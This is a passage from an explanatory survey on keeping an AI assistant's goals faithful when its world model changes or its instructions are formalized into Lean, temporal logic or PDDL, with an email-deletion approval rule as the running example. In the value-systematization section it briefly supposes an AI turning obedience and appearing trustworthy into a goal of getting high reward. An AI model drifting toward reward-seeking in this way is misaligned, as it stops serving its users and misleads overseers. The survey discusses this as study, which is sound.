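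Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem's conclusion weakens only gradually as the errors in its conditions grow. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits of remaining uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In one example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches usually have the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, almost all of it from coins that are very close to fair. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

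A translation that leaves a little uncertainty is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for a strict side constraint. Suppose "the user approved this deletion" carries over into a new model with 0.12 bits of uncertainty per message. The new model might give a definite answer for 88% of messages and even odds for the other 12%. The assistant would then guess wrong for 6% of messages.

Temperature nearly meets the conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, every moderately large region yields almost the same temperature estimate. Given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are nearly independent. If de Blanc's agent finds a new theory that makes the same predictions about these regions and explains what they have in common, the theory must contain something that approximately determines the temperature.

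Many things people value leave less evidence. A painting's canvas may not reveal whether it is the original or a perfect copy, because that is a fact about its history. Whether the user read a message before approving its deletion may be recorded in only one log. An agent can learn the fact from a single record, but that record isn't redundant, so another model could explain everything the two observables have in common without representing the fact.

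Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that minds often converge on the same concepts. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. This evidence is encouraging for common concepts such as colours and animals, but weaker for a concept like consent, where people disagree about borderline cases.

The theorem also requires the two models to agree in their predictions, but agents often change models because the old one predicted badly. The four-cell corridor model predicts that it takes three steps right to get from the left end to the right end, while the five-cell model predicts four. The agents would need to find a narrower set of observations on which the models agree. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to work out which variable in the new model corresponds to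 "approved".

### New possibilities and old probabilities

Sometimes the agent's old ideas were sound but incomplete. Decision theorists call the discovery of new possibilities *growing awareness*. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that his ships might sink, turn back or reach India, but could not have considered that he might discover an unknown continent.

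In their theory, a state specifies what would result from every available act. If the email assistant can delete or archive a message, and either act can leave it recoverable or lost, there are four states, one for each combination of results. If the assistant discovers that a message might also leak to the public, both acts have a third possible result, which makes nine states. If it instead discovers a third act, such as forwarding the message, each of the four original states splits in two, according to whether forwarding leaves the message recoverable or lost.

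In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø propose that when an agent discovers new states, it should instead scale down the probabilities of the old ones proportionally to make room. Suppose the four original states had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the assistant gives the five new ones a total of 0.2. The original states fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so the first is still four times as likely as the last.

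The rule doesn't determine the total of 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism alone leaves the new probabilities partly open, so *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds a further assumption. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) discusses an older rule, from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, that does give a figure. After T observations, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 1/(T + 1). An assistant that has seen nine failures would give a 10% chance to the tenth being of an unfamiliar kind. Schipper shows that De Morgan's rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism but that some other reasonable-looking beliefs about novelty do not.

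Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways awareness can grow. They imagine someone deciding whether to see a film that may be in French or German and may be a thriller or a comedy. Realizing that the language may be easy or hard is a *refinement*, because it splits possibilities the person already had in mind. Realizing that the film may be a drama is an *expansion*, because the old list of genres was incomplete. Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who thought German twice as likely as French should still think so after either discovery.

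Steele and Stefánsson accept that this is plausible for the film but deny that rationality requires it in general. A new possibility can change how the old ones relate to each other and to the evidence, so there is no clear line between the beliefs the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

For example, a message disappears from the mailbox at three in the morning, and the assistant considers two explanations that seemed equally likely beforehand: the user deleted it, or a filter did. The assistant thinks that 40% of filter deletions happen at night but only 10% of the user's, so the filter is now four times as likely. It then realises that a phone can store a deletion and carry it out hours later, so it raises its estimate for the user from 10% to 40%, which makes the two explanations equally likely again. This discovery only refines "the user deleted it", but it rightly changes the ratio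 between the probabilities of the two original explanations, because the time of the deletion no longer favours the filter.

Other authors have weakened or restructured the rule. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) considers a patient who gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor then reports that C has two variants and that tests rule out one of them. Under Piermont's rule, A must remain twice as likely as B, but the patient can divide C's probability between the variants in any way. The new probability of A can therefore be anything from 1/2 to 2/3. A discovery unrelated to any of the patient's existing categories would leave the new beliefs almost unconstrained. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that an agent must work out how its set of possibilities has changed before assigning probabilities. According to Schipper (2025),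 an agent with even slight doubts about its original probabilities may abandon them when it becomes aware of something new.

All these rules concern probabilities. One of Karni and Vierø's axioms does preserve the ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes as awareness grows, but an outcome that nobody had conceived of has no old utility to keep. Suppose deleting a message used to be worth 10 and archiving it 5, and the assistant now sees a 20% chance that deletion will trigger a leak with utility v. Deletion is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2v = 8 + 0.2v, so it is better than archiving only if v is above −15. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine whether v is −10 or −100. Karni and Vierø (2016) later assign a utility to outcomes the agent can't yet imagine, which helps it decide how cautious to be before a discovery, but not how to value a leak once it knows that leaks can happen.

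Refining the world model also leaves more than one way to set the new utilities. When "deleted" splits into "in the trash" and "erased for good", the assistant could copy the old utility to both. If the old utility was 10 and 90% of deleted messages go to the trash, it could instead require the new utilities to average 10 across deleted messages. Utilities of 10 and 10 satisfy this, as do 11 and 1, or 20 and −80. The assistant would be indifferent between the two outcomes with the first pair, but would strongly avoid erasing messages with the last.

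### Whether there is one correct translation

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that if something valuable turns out to consist of something else, the value should carry over by default. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value the moving particles as they valued warmth, and still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter, because the particles are what warmth always was. He prefers this to concluding that warmth was an illusion and that nothing in the universe has the value they cared about.

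Yudkowsky presents this as a recommendation about values, not something the physics implies. People who come to value particle motion have consistent preferences, and so do people who stop caring about warmth. Neither group wants to join the other, so consistency doesn't settle which way a confused person should go. Yudkowsky instead appeals to the intuitions of someone who hasn't yet decided, to whom it would seem strange to value nothing merely because valuable things have parts.

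The default works less well when one old concept covered several things. If people had also counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth, they would have to decide whether both kinds keep their value or only the fireplace kind does. The default can also fail when the valued thing doesn't exist. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory around it. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or they could return to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory and attach those to particle motion. Yudkowsky favours the second option because the theory rested on a factual mistake.

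Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that translating goals between models is a collection of problems that need different solutions. Replacing atoms with subatomic particles changes the level of detail. Translating a gesture that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another requires attention to context. If someone's goal is to find their sister but they have no sister, there is nothing to translate.

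Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes another way values can change as an agent's understanding grows. An agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as utilitarians do when they derive many moral intuitions from a concern for welfare. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, the preservation of existing values. Agents that weigh these differently can start with the same values and end with different ones. An AI system that values both obedience and human morality might systematize them into the goal of doing what people would want in ideal circumstances. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might end up with the goal of getting high reward.

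A value's simplicity also depends on the world model, since an agent can represent a value easily only if it already has the concepts for it. A change of model can therefore make a different value the simplest summary of the old ones. Ngo thinks this makes bizarre microscopic goals less likely than some people fear, because even a superintelligent system would have concepts at many levels, including some close to human flourishing.

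Critics of this account doubt that agents would value simplicity strongly enough to override what they already care about. They argue that if an agent's concept of a friend is accurate, learning about the friend's cells or role in the economy gives it no reason to care about the friend differently. Defenders reply that hardly any concept is precise enough to never need revising. Suppose the assistant takes orders from "the user" and then discovers that two people share the account. It could obey whoever is logged in or only the person who gave the original instruction. Both readings fit everything it has done so far, and it's unclear whether choosing one would change its goal or clarify it.

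Yudkowsky leaves a similar question open about human values. An AI trying to work out what people would want if they knew all the facts could keep their explicit moral theories wherever possible, or discard the theories and start again from basic emotions. Keeping the theories might preserve a great deal of confused and harmful doctrine, but discarding them might lose the belief that all thinking beings have rights, which people may have reached partly through mistaken premises. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the results of both approaches and reject whichever is horrifying, but notes that an ancient Greek in that position might have rejected any future that cared too little about a glorious death in battle.

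## From ordinary language to formal statements, plans and temporal logic

The methods in the last two sections start from a formal goal. Most goals start as sentences, so a person or a program has to write the first formal version. In *autoformalization*, software, now usually a language model, does this by translating ordinary language into a language that a machine can check.

### From a sentence to a formula

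To formalize "delete nothing I have not approved", a translator has to choose symbols, combine them with logical operators, and decide whatever the sentence leaves unstated. A parser then checks the formula's grammar.

Suppose the translator chooses two symbols: *delete* for any step at which the assistant deletes a message, and *approve* for any step at which the user approves a deletion. "No deletion until approval" then becomes

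¬delete W approve

This formula restricts the assistant only up to the first approval. Once the user approves one newsletter, the assistant can delete it, then the tax records, then everything else. A stricter formula demands a new approval after each deletion:

(¬delete W approve) ∧ G(delete → X(¬delete W approve))

This version is unsound because its symbols don't record which message is which, so the assistant can delete a tax return after the user approves deleting a newsletter. It is also incomplete because if the user approves two newsletters in a row, the assistant may delete only one before it has to ask again. To fix the first problem, the translator needs separate symbols for each message, as in the formula ¬delete(m) W yes(m) from the first section, because rearranging the operators can't distinguish one message from another.

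Even that formula lets one approval cover every later deletion of the same message. If the user takes message m back out of the trash, the old yes still counts and the assistant may delete m again. A user who wants to be asked afresh needs a further rule:

G(restore(m) → (¬delete(m) W yes(m)))

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give a robot an instruction of nearly the same shape: after visiting a certain street, it must avoid a parking lot until it reaches a certain house. One of their translators builds such formulas from the outside in, repeatedly choosing a symbol for each open position. For the rule above it would choose G, then →, then restore(m) and W, then ¬ and yes(m), and finally delete(m). Each operator gets exactly as many arguments as it needs, so the output is always well-formed, but it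 can still be wrong. Swapping the last two message symbols would produce an equally well-formed formula that forbids the user from approving a deletion until the assistant has carried it out.

The sentence also relies on conventions that the translator has to notice, such as whether moving a message to the trash counts as deleting it. The formula applies only to the recorded sequence of events, so if the user approved a deletion yesterday and the record starts today, the assistant has to ask again. A parser catches a missing bracket or an operator with no argument, but it doesn't catch any of these problems.

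### One theorem in three versions

Researchers have measured translation errors most thoroughly in mathematics. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, and its main library, Mathlib. A statement *compiles* if Lean recognizes every symbol and the parts fit together. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, even if the mathematician meant something different.

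Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. They give three Lean versions, which in ordinary notation are:

- **A:** If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x).
- **B:** If K is compact and f is continuous on K, then ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x).
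- **C:** If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three statements compile, but only A is the theorem. B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no point x. C is true but trivial because it lets x depend on y, so one can always choose x = y. It therefore doesn't imply that f has a maximum. An automated prover would reveal the mistake in B but not the one in C.

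The same swap can occur in an instruction. "One person must approve every deletion" requires the same person to approve them all, while "every deletion must have a person who approves it" allows a different person each time.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested how well such mechanical checks detect errors by altering many of the Lean statements in a set of English and Lean pairs. Checking whether a statement compiled detected 11.4% of the altered ones. Checking whether a program could prove the statement detected 41.2%, but wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. The proof check detected 62% of dropped hypotheses, which often make a theorem false, but only 18% of errors in the types of objects, such as a whole number in place of a real number.

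### How often a compiling statement is wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into formal language. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For every system, the share of translations that compiled was higher than the share accepted, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. A small gap did not mean that a system was accurate, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap but only about 29% of its translations compiled.

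The gap between the share of statements that compiled and the share the judges accepted was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialized model, and revise its work after reading Lean's error messages. It produced 198 compiling statements (87.2%), of which the judges accepted 131 (57.7% of the total). Three human reviewers examined the 67 rejected statements, and a majority found real errors in 54 and none in the other 13. Mistranslations therefore accounted for at least 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap.

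One of the 54 came from a theorem about complex functions. The theorem requires the function to turn every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version required only that, for every loop in the region, some shrinkable loop exists. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition excluded no functions.

The gap came largely from Lean's error messages. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this feedback and no other tool, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. The share of compiling statements that the judges accepted, however, fell from 83% to 63%. An agent that revises until the errors disappear can remove an error by changing the statement's meaning. Across all the versions with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or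 two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Some of this drop is probably because harder statements take longer, so it doesn't show that extra revisions make translations worse.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools, produced compiling translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted translations for 83.3% of the statements from each model. Zhang and colleagues had two recent models review the 54 rejections, and the reviewers attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. But one reviewer was Opus 5.5 itself, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

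More advanced mathematics is harder to translate, partly because the translation may need definitions that Mathlib lacks. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system translated 9.8% of the theorems, examples and exercises correctly. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%. All the systems were open-weight models weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 75% of a test set of statements. Even so, the results show that compile rate can be a misleading measure of correctness, since the system with the highest rate, 27.3%, had only 2.3% of its statements judged correct.

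### Five kinds of error

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research problems. Mathematicians and AI systems try to prove or disprove them, and in 2026 a formal proof written for one of these statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem:

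| Category | Corrected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | The translator dropped a hypothesis or used the wrong quantifier or connective |
| Semantic | 103 | A type or operation in Lean differed from its counterpart on paper |
| Implicit convention | 23 | The source omitted something experts take for granted |
| Reporting | 15 | The problem changed as later authors repeated it |
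| Syntactic | 9 | Lean grouped the symbols differently from how the translator intended |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source contained a mathematical mistake |

The first two categories account for 84% of the corrections, but the proportions may differ among undiscovered errors. Contributors find many mistakes when a program proves or disproves a statement suspiciously easily, so a subtle change that leaves the problem hard is more likely to go unnoticed. A later audit of 100 human-reviewed statements from the collection found that at least 14 were unfaithful.

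For goals, it helps to sort the errors by what the translator got wrong.

A **dropped condition** can make a statement too strong or too weak. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of "a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous" that omitted "closed". The resulting statement is false because 1/x is continuous on the open interval (0, 1) but not uniformly continuous there. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a problem that asked for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds. The Lean version omitted the second request, which made the problem easier.

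A translation has the **wrong scope** when every word has a formal counterpart but an operator applies to too much or too little. One entry in *Formal Conjectures* covered Erdős problem 1054, which asks whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite for a certain function f. A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside the limit, so Lean took the upper limit of the true-or-false statements "f(n)/n = ∞", all of which are false. Version C of the extreme value theorem also has a scope error.

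A **wrong referent** is a symbol that looks right but stands for something else. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because the natural numbers contain nothing below zero. Mathlib also defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. In *Beyond Compilation*, the agent mistranslated the statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Under Mathlib's definition, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions, so the translated statement is false. Strong models make such errors too. Opus 5.5 tried to count the different groups with n elements, but its Lean code compared them all using the same default multiplication, so it counted only one even for n = 4, where there are two.

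The source may also leave a **convention implicit**. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of a question about sets of numbers up to N. The question was meant only for large N, but the first Lean version covered every N. Another example is Erdős problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that no prime power of a certain size divides. If one such power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, its editors added a condition to exclude this case and two restrictions on the polynomial's degree. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) translated a large part of statistical learning theory into Lean and had to supply many technical assumptions that standard textbooks omit.

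Finally, the **source may be flawed**, and a perfect translation then reproduces the mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. This formula has x and u swapped. For n = 1, it gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. Swapping them back gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. The Lean version also left out the definition of u, so correcting the source would not have been enough.

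The audit covered five widely used collections of Lean problems and later versions of them, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the software certified a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. The total includes some defects more than once because several collections are copies of one another.

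### What Erdős meant

Erdős's problems show how hard it can be to find the original statement that a formal one should match. In late 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this version mistakenly included an extra hypothesis. The proof did not use that hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it.

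Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out a further discrepancy in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread that Nguyễn started. According to Bloom, Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one is in two collections that Erdős wrote alone in 1997. Aristotle proved the easier version, and its proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it in 1997, but called this pure speculation. He also gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the short argument that settles the easier version, so Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked it. The Lean statement was therefore faithful to a question Erdős wrote down, but nobody knows whether it was the one he meant to ask.

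The published wording of problem 728 was clearly not what Erdős meant. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both greater than εn and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a solution when n is large, because both products are then n!·n!. The corrected version requires ε to be small and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, which excludes this solution when n is large.

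The wording of problem 918 changed between two papers. It concerns an infinite graph and the number of colours needed to give connected points different colours. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal asked for a graph in which certain smaller parts need *at most* a countably infinite number of colours. In a 1969 paper, "at most" is missing, so those parts must need *exactly* that many. If a part may leave out connections, no such graph exists, because a part with no connections needs only one colour. Readers noticed this trivial answer, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-search system, found another for the version in which parts must keep all their connections. The contributors then restored "at most".

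In all three cases, mathematicians could compare published sources and knew that a famous problem should not have a one-line solution. Both safeguards are usually missing when a user instructs an assistant, because the user states the instruction only once and welcomes an easy solution.

### Temporal logic for agents

Translations into LTL show a similar gap between grammar and meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a system on requirements from thirteen fields, including robotics, medical devices and software security. The system first writes a stylized English sentence using words such as "always" and "until", which a fixed program then converts into LTL. In tests, 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, meaning they allowed exactly the same sequences of events. The best of the three comparison models, GPT-4o, Gemini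 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4% with five worked examples. All three date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

Many of the errors could not be detected without knowing the intended meaning. The system also checked that each formula allowed some sequences of events and ruled out others, and 86.2% of its outputs passed. Quansah and Bonnah sorted by hand 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed this check. In 41 the scope was wrong, and in 28 the system had confused similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until". Another 17 had wrong, missing or invented symbols.

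A scope error can remove a side constraint almost entirely. Suppose the user adds, "If I ever say no to deleting a message, never delete it." The correct formula is

G(no(m) → G ¬delete(m))

If the first G covers only no(m), it becomes

(G no(m)) → G ¬delete(m)

This protects the message only if the user says no at every step, forever. It is grammatical and rules out some behaviour, so it would pass both of the system's automatic checks.

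Translations also often go wrong in the choice of symbols. When Quansah and Bonnah removed the symbol definitions from their system, the share of equivalent formulas fell from 27.8% to 19.3%.

More recent models do well on requirements with a clear structure. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers assessed all 450 formulas by hand. Average success on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Quansah and Bonnah, because Quansah and Bonnah used a far larger and more varied set and counted any departure from one reference formula as an error.

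Length and apparent difficulty mattered less than whether the parts of a sentence matched the operators of LTL. All six models succeeded every time on a requirement that the researchers had rated hard, in which a system retries a failed setup until one of several things happens. They did worst on two short requirements about permissions:

- One allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong formula required that an override be available when neither condition held. It did not forbid an override when one did.
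- The other allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of the translations were correct.

The approval rule is also a permission with an exception. A model that made the first mistake might translate "delete only what I approve" as G(yes(m) → F delete(m)). This formula requires the assistant to delete every approved message but also allows it to delete unapproved ones.

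The models also gave different answers on different attempts. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate but the least consistent. On average, only 37% of pairs of its formulas for the same requirement had the same structure. Some of the differing formulas were equivalent but others were not, so an agent that translates its instructions afresh in each session may sometimes follow a different rule.

### Planning problems

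An agent that needs to find a sequence of actions may describe its task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain* file lists the available actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. A *problem* file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner program then searches for actions that lead from the initial state to one where the goal is true. Any plan it finds is correct for the task in the files, but the translator may have misstated any part of that task.

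Suppose the mailbox holds three old newsletters, and the user would agree to delete the first two but not the third. A translator writes the goal as "no old newsletter is in the mailbox" and gives the action delete(m) a single precondition, that m is in the mailbox. The planner then returns a valid plan, as short as possible, that deletes all three newsletters without consulting the user.

The translator could add approved(m) as a precondition of delete(m), along with an action ask(m) whose effect is approved(m). The planner then returns three questions, each followed by a deletion. In basic PDDL an action's effects are certain, so under this definition asking always produces approval. If the user says no to the third newsletter, an assistant that carries out the plan without checking the answer will delete it anyway.

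The goal is also wrong, because the user asked only to remove whatever they approved, not to empty the folder. A better translation gives ask(m) the effect asked(m) and has the assistant plan twice. The first plan's goal is to have asked about every old newsletter. The assistant then records the user's real answers in a new problem file, with the goal that every approved newsletter is gone. Because approved(m) is still a precondition of delete(m), and no action in the files can make it true, the second plan can delete only the first two.

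The lists of objects and facts can also be wrong. If the translator leaves one newsletter off the list, "every old newsletter" covers only the others, and the planner will report success with the missing one still in the mailbox. If the user replies "that one looks interesting" about a message and the translator records the reply as an approval, the planner will treat that message as safe to delete.

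Finding a plan is therefore weak evidence that the translation is right, and it is weakest for side constraints. Removing a precondition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, because every plan that worked before still works, and others may become valid. In mathematics, by contrast, dropping a hypothesis often makes a theorem false, so a failed proof attempt can expose the omission.

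## Checking whether a formal translation kept the meaning

Only the user knows the intended meaning, so no program can settle whether a translation is faithful. If two users mean different things by "approved" but give a program the same sentence and formula, its answer will be wrong for one of them. Software can still catch some errors by comparing the formula with a paraphrase, a second formula, the individual phrases of the sentence, or the user's answers about particular cases, though each comparison misses some errors.

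### Translating back and forth

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check that needs no reference formula. A language model turns a sentence into a formula. A separate call to the model describes that formula in English, without access to the original sentence, and another call turns the description into a new formula. A solver then looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the translation passes.

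They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the type of rule. For each failure, the model judged which step had gone wrong and redid the work from there, up to three times. This raised the pass rates to between 78.9% and 85.7%.

To check whether formulas that passed the solver's test had kept their rules' meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a smaller language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as drifting if the two seemed contradictory or unrelated. After repairs, rules that failed the test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, but about 16% of passing rules drifted too. This measure is rough, since a bad English description can cause both drift and a failed test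 even when the first formula is right. One of the researchers also judged 25 of the formulas without seeing the test results and found only minor flaws, in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed.

An error can survive the round trip if the later steps copy it. Suppose the user's rule covers the whole mailbox, but the translator writes ¬delete(m) W yes(m) only for every newsletter m. The model describes this formula as "Do not delete a newsletter before the user approves its deletion", then turns the description back into the same formula. The translation passes, although the assistant may now delete a tax return without asking. If the last two steps were perfect, every formula would pass, including the wrong ones. The solver's test could therefore become less informative as models get better at those steps. Comparing the English description with the original sentence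 would expose this error, but the solver compares only the formulas.

A correct formula can also fail the check because of a harmless rewording. Suppose the translator correctly writes ¬delete(m) W yes(m) for every message m, and the model describes this as "Every message stays until the user approves its deletion". Most readers would accept that description. But if the last step translates "until" as U instead of W, the new formula also requires the approval to come eventually, so the solver reports a disagreement. Amrollahi and colleagues saw similar failures when the model restated a legal exception in positive terms and the last step inverted its meaning.

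### Formalizing twice in different languages

Another approach is to generate many formulas and choose the most common one. Dai and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, a program must take a list of numbers and return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 formulas from one model, 8 wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only 5 were correct, so the most common formula would be wrong.

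Dai and colleagues use *contrapuntal languages* to try to make repeated mistakes less likely. Their program cuts a set of sample formulas into fragments and uses these to build two small formal languages. Both can express every sample, but they divide it differently. For "deleted → approved", one language might have a single symbol for "if deleted, then ...", while the other has separate symbols for "if ... then ..." and "deleted". The model formalizes the task ten times in each language. The program accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

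They tested the method on two sets of programming tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. A formula counted as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected the outputs of faulty programs. On LiveCodeBench, the harder set, 50% to 69% of the formulas the method accepted were correct, depending on the model and its settings. The range was 28% to 61% for voting and 11% to 43% for round-trip checking.

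However, the method accepted a formula for only 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while round-trip checking accepted one for 52%. The initial samples contained a correct formula for only 13% of the tasks, so round-trip checking must have accepted wrong formulas for many of the others.

Using two languages reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. On LiveCodeBench, two wrong formulas agreed 10.1% of the time when they were in the same language and 5.7% of the time when they were in different languages. On the easier set, the rate fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%. The formulas in both languages come from the same samples, so a misreading shared by all the samples can appear in both.

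Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguity. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the task description doesn't mention empty words. For one case with an empty word, 8 of 10 formulas in one language required the answer "false", while all 10 in the other required "true". Formulas in the same language mostly agreed, so only comparing the languages showed that the user had to decide which answer they wanted.

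### Matching phrase by phrase

A more direct check compares each part of the sentence with the corresponding part of the formula. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, which tests this skill on 460 mathematical statements and their Lean translations. A model receives both versions and the relevant definitions and assumptions. It links each phrase to its formal counterpart and labels the link faithful or unfaithful. If a phrase has no counterpart, one end of the link stays empty, which exposes omissions. In the email example, a link between "nothing" and "every newsletter" would reveal the error that survived the round trip.

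Finding an error in a translation may require reading more than the sentence that was translated. For example, one textbook theorem applies to vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but a published translation covered only the complex numbers. The theorem uses a symbol for the numbers that the book defines earlier.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at locating defects. Its overall verdicts averaged 93.1% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Most of the defects it missed were in phrases it had never linked correctly. Someone who fixed only the defects it reported would often still have a wrong translation.

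Feng and colleagues also withheld the context from some statements, so that 85 of them could be faithful or unfaithful depending on the reading. Models could label these undecidable, but Astra did so for only 28.2% of them and usually chose a reading instead. When the researchers supplied each reading, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It mainly had trouble noticing that the text left a choice open, which is when a translator most needs to ask the user.

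### Asking about concrete cases

A user who can't read logic can still say whether a particular outcome is acceptable. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses this idea in Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java programs into executable checks. Monty generates five candidate checks and discards any that do not compile. It then runs the program on many automatically generated inputs (*fuzz testing*) to see which candidates hold. A language model also scores how well the clauses of each candidate match those of the original sentence. Liu and colleagues first asked models whether the candidate and the sentence were equivalent as a whole, but the models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

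Monty keeps two candidates: the best match that the program satisfies and the best match that the program violates. It keeps both because the program may be faulty, and the user may have written the sentence to find the fault. If both candidates match the sentence well enough, Monty finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user about it. This is a form of *active learning*, in which software chooses the examples it asks about. In one case, the sentence was about inserting an element into a list, and the two candidates disagreed only when the element was "null", Java's marker for a missing object.

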